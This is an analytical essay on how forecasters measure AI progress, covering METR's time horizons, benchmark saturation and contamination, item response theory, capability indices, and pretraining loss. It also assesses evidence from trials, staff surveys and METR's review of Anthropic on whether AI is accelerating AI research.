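Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers, businesspeople and journalists widely rely on METR's chart. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR also produced the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates earlier. If METR's methods share a bias, forecasts that seem to agree may all contain it.

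METR also has too few staff to test every important model. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, the chart did not include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no later update as of October. Forecasters who relied on the chart therefore went months without a new measurement, while the time horizon may have more than doubled.

METR has been unusually open about its work. It publishes its data and analysis code, which let ErnestScribbler, Nguyen and Fithian test its conclusions, and it found and corrected the mistake in its own curve fitting. But about 85% of the tasks are private, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can check the statistics much more easily than the tasks. Because the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, another organization could test METR's conclusions better by writing its own tasks, timing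 its own workers and measuring some of the same models than by reanalyzing METR's data.

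## Benchmark scores and combined capability scales

Forecasters could depend less on METR by using the many other benchmarks researchers already run. These cover mathematics, science, vision and everyday computer use as well as software, and collecting the published scores costs very little. But a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, which AI systems now often pass through in less than two years.

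### How quickly benchmarks expire

| Benchmark | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 100%, or 70.3% on the standard setup |

Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many academic fields. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in a 2025 paper of the same name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a newer score for Fable 5.2.

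ARC-AGI-3, another reasoning test, saturated even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models could solve almost none. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, while Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The choice of setup therefore determines which company appears to be ahead.

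Models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, so nobody could have extrapolated a trend. They could have scored that low whether they were eight months or ten years from passing the test.

### What can distort a score

Saturation hides further progress. However much better a model is than GPT-6.2 Astra, it can score at most 4.2 points higher on ARC-AGI-2. Faulty questions can put the highest achievable score below 100%, so the possible gain may be even smaller.

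Contamination happens when a model's training data include the test questions. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's questions by itself and has memorized the answers to 30% of all the questions. It will score about 65%. Contamination is hard for outsiders to prove, as with Claude Opus 4.6's strong results on METR's public tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends publishing the result for every question so that analysts can check whether the questions consistently measure one ability or whether something else, such as contamination or formatting, is affecting the scores.

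Companies can also optimise for a test, as Meta did when it tuned a model for a public leaderboard. A milder version is to focus on the skills that a popular test rewards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used models' scores across 38 benchmarks to predict their score on each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. Focusing on code is not improper, but a forecaster who looked only at coding tests would overestimate these models' general capability.

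A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusion people draw from them. For example, people might use SWE-bench Verified to judge how long a software task a model can complete. But when Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified scores to predict METR's time horizons, the predictions for models outside the fitted sample were worse than guessing the average. A good score on one software test therefore can't substitute for a good score on another, though the comparison used few models and doesn't show that the benchmark is useless.

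### What an average hides

An average score is also a weak measure of reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. These five averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

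The drop shows that many of the errors were on questions the models sometimes get right. If the models had always failed the same few questions, the stricter rule would have changed little. For comparison, a system with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would have an 86% chance of five successes in a row and a 5% chance of a hundred.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models are probably more reliable on ordinary easy questions. The result still matters for timelines because most definitions of AGI require a system to do whole jobs. Forecasters who expect AGI when average scores approach 100% may predict it too early.

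### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a system with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, whereas item response theory infers difficulty from the test results.

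The same equation can put whole benchmarks on one scale. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a = 1, and we set the difficulty of the easy one at 0. System Y has scores on both benchmarks, X only on the easy one, and Z only on the hard one.

| System | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
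| Y | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 27% | 3 |

Rearranging the equation gives θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)). Y scored 88% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty. It scored 12% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, which must therefore be 4. Z scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 1 unit below that difficulty, at 3. Z is therefore more capable than X despite its much lower score, and we can predict that it would get about 95% on the easy benchmark.

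The link between the two benchmarks depends entirely on Y. If Y had scored 18% on the hard test, the test's estimated difficulty would fall to about 3.5 and Z's estimated ability to about 2.5, even though Z had not changed.

*Position* (2025) points out that under item response theory, two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates, because correct answers count for more on questions that better separate strong models from weak ones. The estimate therefore reflects a particular idea of ability and is not a kind of average score.

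Small samples are another problem. Thousands of people may take a school examination, but there are far fewer AI models, and many are closely related models from the same company. Simulations in *Can we trust item response theory for AI evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) show that small or clustered samples of models can make both the estimates of questions' properties and the ranking of models unstable. In the simulations of *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding questions made the estimates of models' abilities more accurate but generally did little for the estimates of questions' properties, which improved when more models were tested.

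### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues applied a similar equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with different units and continually updated data.

The index uses each benchmark's average score because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. Its results therefore depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If somebody split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count almost twice as much. The index also reduces ability to one number, which works fairly well on average but misses differences such as Claude's strength in coding.

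The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To make these scores easier to interpret, they related them to METR's time horizons. A model with ability C has a time horizon of roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. This formula explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark with enough data.

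The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45–0.67), so the implied time horizon doubled about every four months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated three years ahead and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028 (interval 2.6–30 weeks).

This forecast has done well so far. Its trend line and formula imply a time horizon of about 39 hours for November 2026, or 27 hours if we start from GPT-5's own score. METR's new tasks that month suggested a horizon of about a working week. This is only one result, and it isn't fully independent because the formula came from METR's earlier data. But it suggests that a cheap combination of public scores can track an expensive measurement over a year.

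The index is less reliable for detecting changes in the rate of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the runs without one. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just sped up, a detection would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration.

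More data can strengthen such a finding. In the historical record, Ho and colleagues found that the best models began improving 1.95 times as fast in about April 2024. Epoch AI later found nearly the same increase on the ECI, starting at the same time. The ECI analysis shares much of its method and data with Ho and colleagues' work, so METR's time horizons are a better independent check. Their growth sped up by a smaller amount, 40%, in October 2024.

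### Estimating algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how quickly better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given ability. They assumed that ability equals k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the methods. They estimated an average k of 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the best models from all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

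The range around that figure runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. It is that wide largely because of uncertainty in k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate for only three families of four models each. One family gives a factor of four a year and another gives 20. At those rates, a thousandfold gain in effective compute from better methods alone would take five years and 2.3 years, respectively. The central estimate of six is similar to earlier estimates, but it hardly narrows the range of inputs to the compute-based models of AGI dates.

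### Costa's audit of the public record

An index can use only what developers and evaluators publish. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He then audited the data available on 12 August 2026. His sample has 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 with openly available weights.

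Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open systems have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Among the closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but only eight have a compute estimate, and no closed system released in 2026 has one. Anyone who fits a curve relating compute to time horizons is therefore using seven older systems that nobody chose for the purpose, and cannot tell whether the curve holds for newer or open systems.

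The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 (73.2%) of the record's 71 quantitative observations of capability, effects or resources. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to 1.85 equally large sources. Costa points out that 52 measurements from one set of tasks are not 52 independent confirmations, though he doesn't criticize METR for this.

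Costa then examined the effect of revising a test, using seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its task set. He plotted the logarithm of each system's new time horizon against the logarithm of its old one. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390; it would have been 1 if the revision had multiplied every time horizon by the same number. Each doubling on the old scale therefore corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing that by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found with the new tasks.

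The result can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, an exam-style test in many subjects. For six systems tested on both, the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 using log-odds, 1.312 using plain percentages and 1.984 using logarithms. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same data that the two tests share a scale or that they don't.

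These comparisons are too small to reliably detect moderate distortions. A slope must differ from 1 by about 25% for them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 systems for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

This matters more the further ahead a forecaster looks. If the true slope is 1.25 and a forecaster assumes 1, a target that seems a year away is about ten weeks closer, and one that seems five years away is a year closer. For the next year or two, then, the choice between the recent and long-run doubling times matters more than an imperfect link between test versions.

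Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems partly because his planned analysis needed them, so his percentages don't describe all public evidence. METR's share is 73.2% partly because he recorded two time horizons, at 50% and 80% reliability, for each of 26 systems, which apparently accounts for all 52 of METR's observations. Counting each system once would reduce that share to 58%. Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores show that public benchmark data are much more plentiful than his sample suggests. METR also retested 14 models when it revised its tasks, twice as many as in Costa's comparison.

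His main finding is harder to dismiss. Other benchmarks can't reveal how much training compute companies used when they keep it secret, and a larger sample of open systems would help only if somebody measured their time horizons.

### What an anchor panel would fix

An anchor panel is a group of systems or test questions that researchers measure under both the old and the new version of a test. In the earlier example, the panel had only one system, Y. With 30 systems, an error in one score would barely change the estimated link between the two versions, and researchers could estimate whether the new version stretches the scale as well as shifting it.

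Choosing the systems well matters as much as having enough of them. Costa recommends picking systems that span the range of old scores and come from different model families, and allowing for measurement error in both versions. His own calculation treated the old scores as exact. This usually makes the estimated slope too shallow, so the true slope for METR's revision may be above 1.206.

Open-weight systems would make good anchors because anyone can keep a copy and retest it years later, whereas companies can withdraw closed models. Costa proposes testing a panel of open systems repeatedly. The 35 open systems in his sample already have compute estimates, so running METR's tasks on them would also fill the largest gap in his table. At METR's pace of one to two weeks per model, testing 30 one at a time would take 30 to 60 weeks, though most of the work could probably run in parallel.

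The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the link would be weakest for the newest systems, where forecasters need it most. The panel would also have to include a few closed models. An anchor panel also would not make a test valid, and fixed questions eventually leak into training data.

### What AI companies measure internally

Companies can measure their own models before release and with full knowledge of how they trained them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) for using such data to compare models on a common measure, log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model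 gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki published 13 OpenAI models' loss on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

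Loss doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do, but nobody knows how to convert it into a milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732. That range is two and a half to four months away at the recent rate of improvement, or one and a half to two and a half years away at the earlier rate. The date depends almost entirely on whether the acceleration is real and will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is probably real, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

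Anthropic replied with its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, lists the figures from Kaplan's charts, including scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

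| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |

The two Sonnet models have the same loss but differ by more than ten points on the index. OpenAI's o3 has a slightly worse loss than GPT-4.5 but is much more capable. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress in 2024 and 2025.

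The two companies' losses can't be compared because the companies used different test data. Davidmanheim also explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. The AECI comparison is imperfect too, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones.

Kaplan's charts also show how far public data lag behind unreleased models. Fable 5 scored 169.9 on the AECI in June and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August, a gain of about 2.4 points a month. At that rate, the unreleased model's lead of 6.9 points over Fable 5.2 equals about three months of progress. A constant lag delays what outsiders see but doesn't change the growth rate they measure. If companies start to hold models back for longer, progress will look slower to outsiders than it is.

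### Training compute as a measure of capability

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributes most recent gains to better algorithms, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic hasn't said which models were below 10²⁶, and a reader of that post pointed out that the company's largest models could still be above it.

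This matters for estimates like Ho and colleagues'. If outsiders overestimate a model's training compute, they attribute too much of the model's performance to compute and too little to better methods. With k at 0.168, overestimating compute threefold lowers the estimated quality of the methods by 0.18 units, or more than seven months of progress at the estimated rate. If compute estimates are too high for recent models but not for older ones, algorithmic progress has been faster than the calculation suggests.

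### Google DeepMind's index and what outsiders can't check

Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the index had risen at a steady rate, although the company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed that score to more computing power and organizational investment, which fits its wider finding that AI had not significantly sped up its research. But a single high score at the end of a series could also be the start of a faster trend, and scores from later models are needed to tell.

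DeepMind's steady line is consistent with the acceleration on the ECI, because the two indices combine different data and a steady rise on one scale can be an accelerating rise on another. A company's claim that progress is steady therefore applies only to its own index.

Outsiders can't rerun any of these measurements because they don't have OpenAI's test code or the unreleased models. They also can't confirm how much compute a training run used. Even evaluators with privileged access may be unable to share what they see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, because it might have helped competitors.

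Checking these measures will matter more if governments or companies begin to use them as limits, since developers would then have a reason to make their models look less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z. They think auditors would notice such crude tricks, though subtler ones might be hard even to define.

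Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. Scoring loss per character of text instead of per token would keep differences in how models divide up words from affecting the comparison. Forecasters could then compare companies on one scale, if the companies let the third party test their unreleased models and publish the results.

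## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Anyone who extrapolates a capability trend assumes that developers will keep improving AI at roughly the past pace. If AI speeds up its own development, past trends understate future progress. A milestone four years away at the old pace is two years away if progress is now twice as fast and stays at that pace, and about 15 months away if the pace has already doubled and keeps doubling every year. Many forecasters who expect AGI before 2030 assume some acceleration like this, so measurements of it affect their dates more than most other evidence does.

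Forecasters also have to avoid counting the effect twice. If AI's help caused part of the recent rise in scores, a forecast that extends that trend already includes today's speed-up, so only a further speed-up should make the forecast date earlier.

### From faster coding to faster progress

People who claim that AI speeds up AI research may mean that AI does a larger share of the research tasks, that each researcher gets more done, that an AI company as a whole makes discoveries faster, or that the company's models improve faster. These quantities can differ a lot.

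Suppose AI makes a share p of a researcher's work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. An hour's work then takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the researcher works faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole goes 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the work would go only twice as fast. For a researcher to work ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

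Experiments need computing power, so Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for research. AI models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster researchers don't directly increase. The table shows the example at each of these stages, assuming better software provides half of the growth in effective compute.

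| Quantity | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Coding, half of the work | 8 times |
| A researcher's whole job | 1.78 times |
| Software progress, with unchanged research compute | 1.37 times |
| Growth in effective compute | 1.19 times |

An eightfold speed-up in coding could therefore be hard to detect in a capability index.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much more research each person was doing. People can also change how much of their time they spend coding, so producing eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean they coded eight times as fast.

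The formula above applies when researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers who previously spent half their time coding could at most double their code output, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. Kwa concluded that code must partly substitute for other work. For example, a researcher might run more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

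In a standard economic model of substitution, a researcher's output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.83 times. Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in a researcher's output |
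| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The estimates in the last column hardly change with how easily code replaces other work. If it replaces other work easily, people spend more time coding, and a modest speed-up in coding can explain the extra code. If it doesn't, they spend less time coding, so the speed-up must be much larger, which frees a lot of time for other work. Kwa notes that the close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the estimate is least sensitive to substitution when code output rises about 7.4-fold.

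The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at a half after asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the increase would be 1.87 times. He also thinks AI speeds up the writing of routine code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers' code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

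One of Kwa's colleagues at METR replied that these effects could together reduce the eightfold increase to about 2.5-fold, in which case a researcher's output would rise only about 1.6-fold. Other readers objected that much of the new code may be for Anthropic's products and not its research, and that staff may write more code because the company tracks and publicizes the total. One reader suggested a simple way to measure wordiness, which is to have AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code.

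Given these objections, the code figure can't establish that researchers' output doubled. Even Kwa's estimate does not imply that Anthropic's progress doubled. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress doubles only when labour becomes 3.5 times as productive. If labour becomes 2.5 times as productive, software progress is about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress.

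### Randomized trials with software developers

A randomized trial avoids having to infer productivity from code volume. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

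Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers forecast beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Earlier field studies had found that AI increased output by 14–51%, but they measured output by lines of code, submissions or similar counts, which can rise without anyone doing more useful work. Becker and colleagues had the developers define each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed.

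The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The result therefore does not show that AI slows down less experienced people or researchers starting new projects. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed will probably stay relevant longer, because most later estimates of AI's effect on research rely partly on people's impressions.

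METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), suggest that AI had become more helpful. The original developers took 18% less time on tasks when using AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

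METR's study design had stopped working because developers no longer wanted to give up AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Withholding tasks can greatly bias the result. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on half of their tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only the first half, the measured saving will be 10%. METR therefore thinks the true effect was probably larger than the one it measured.

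Measuring how long tasks took had also become harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding the tasks that AI helps with most, but would be less representative of ordinary work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would also prevent this, but even more developers might refuse to join.

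### What staff surveys can measure

Surveys are cheap, and companies can easily run them on the researchers who matter most for timelines. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

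The speedup on a task overstates AI's benefit when the task would not have been worth doing without AI. A researcher who uses AI to make an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of ten hours has worked 60 times as fast, but the chart may add little to the research.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined the claims of seven people who said that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, METR was confident that the person was exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the volunteers may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

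Anthropic has used staff surveys for more important decisions. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found several faults:

- The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so somebody who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as somebody who thought it was 0.1%.
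- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic privately questioned five people whose answers implied higher risk, but not those whose answers implied lower risk.
- Employees are probably poor judges of AI's effect on their work, as the developers in the 2025 trial were.

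Anthropic had also reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

Surveys about speed have a different weakness from the question about replacing researchers, because respondents can overestimate how much faster AI makes them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median Anthropic researcher said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that the average for its successor, Mythos Preview, was four times. Greenblatt estimated the true figure at about 1.6. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast,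 so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold figure to 2.7, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff make that error.

METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge gains from AI more accurately than individual staff do. Repeating a survey with the same people and wording would also show whether the gains are growing, provided respondents exaggerate by the same amount each time.

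### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records to see whether the company's progress had sped up. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives many of the details. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

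METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

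The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR also included other developers' models, it fell to 1.4. Todd had suggested in the spring that Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on such indices, which would make its trend look steeper than the whole field's. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

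METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, while other factors probably contributed to the initial increase in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

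Readers must largely take this attribution on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which of them relied on redacted material. It acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The measured acceleration also has a wide interval.

There is some reason to trust the result, because METR had no financial stake in it and it surprised people who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Neither reason shows that the 80% figure is precise, however.

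*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates what the result would imply. Cotra now works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence. If AI doubled capability growth only through better software, software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' productivity would have to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. She suggested about ten times, because productivity must rise further to keep up the pace as improvements get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported an increase of about 12 times.

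Her figure is much higher than Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter. In the same simple model, where software provides half of the growth, Kwa's figure would make capabilities grow only 1.3 times as fast. Kwa counted only help with coding, and models had improved by the autumn, which could explain part of the difference. The rest of the difference would mean either that factors other than AI contributed more than METR thinks or that these models of research are wrong.

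Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that factors other than AI contributed more to the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. After accounting for this, he puts AI's share below 50%. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question, because a company can increase its computing power for experiments without training larger final models.

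### Google DeepMind's report and Anthropic's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt also reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% represented 12% of all research work and took people no time, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.14, before counting any help AI gave with the rest. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in a capability index.

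However, in an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). AI may have become more helpful since October, or he may only have used a looser standard than the company's own analysis did.

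Both statements could also be true of the same period. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need to automate more research just to maintain their pace. Improvements get harder to find, so AI could be essential to this year's progress without making it faster than last year's. A timeline forecast depends on whether the pace has risen, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks provide little evidence about that.

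The 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic and the steady trend at DeepMind may also reflect real differences in the companies' research. Distinguishing these from differences in their tests would require a shared index.

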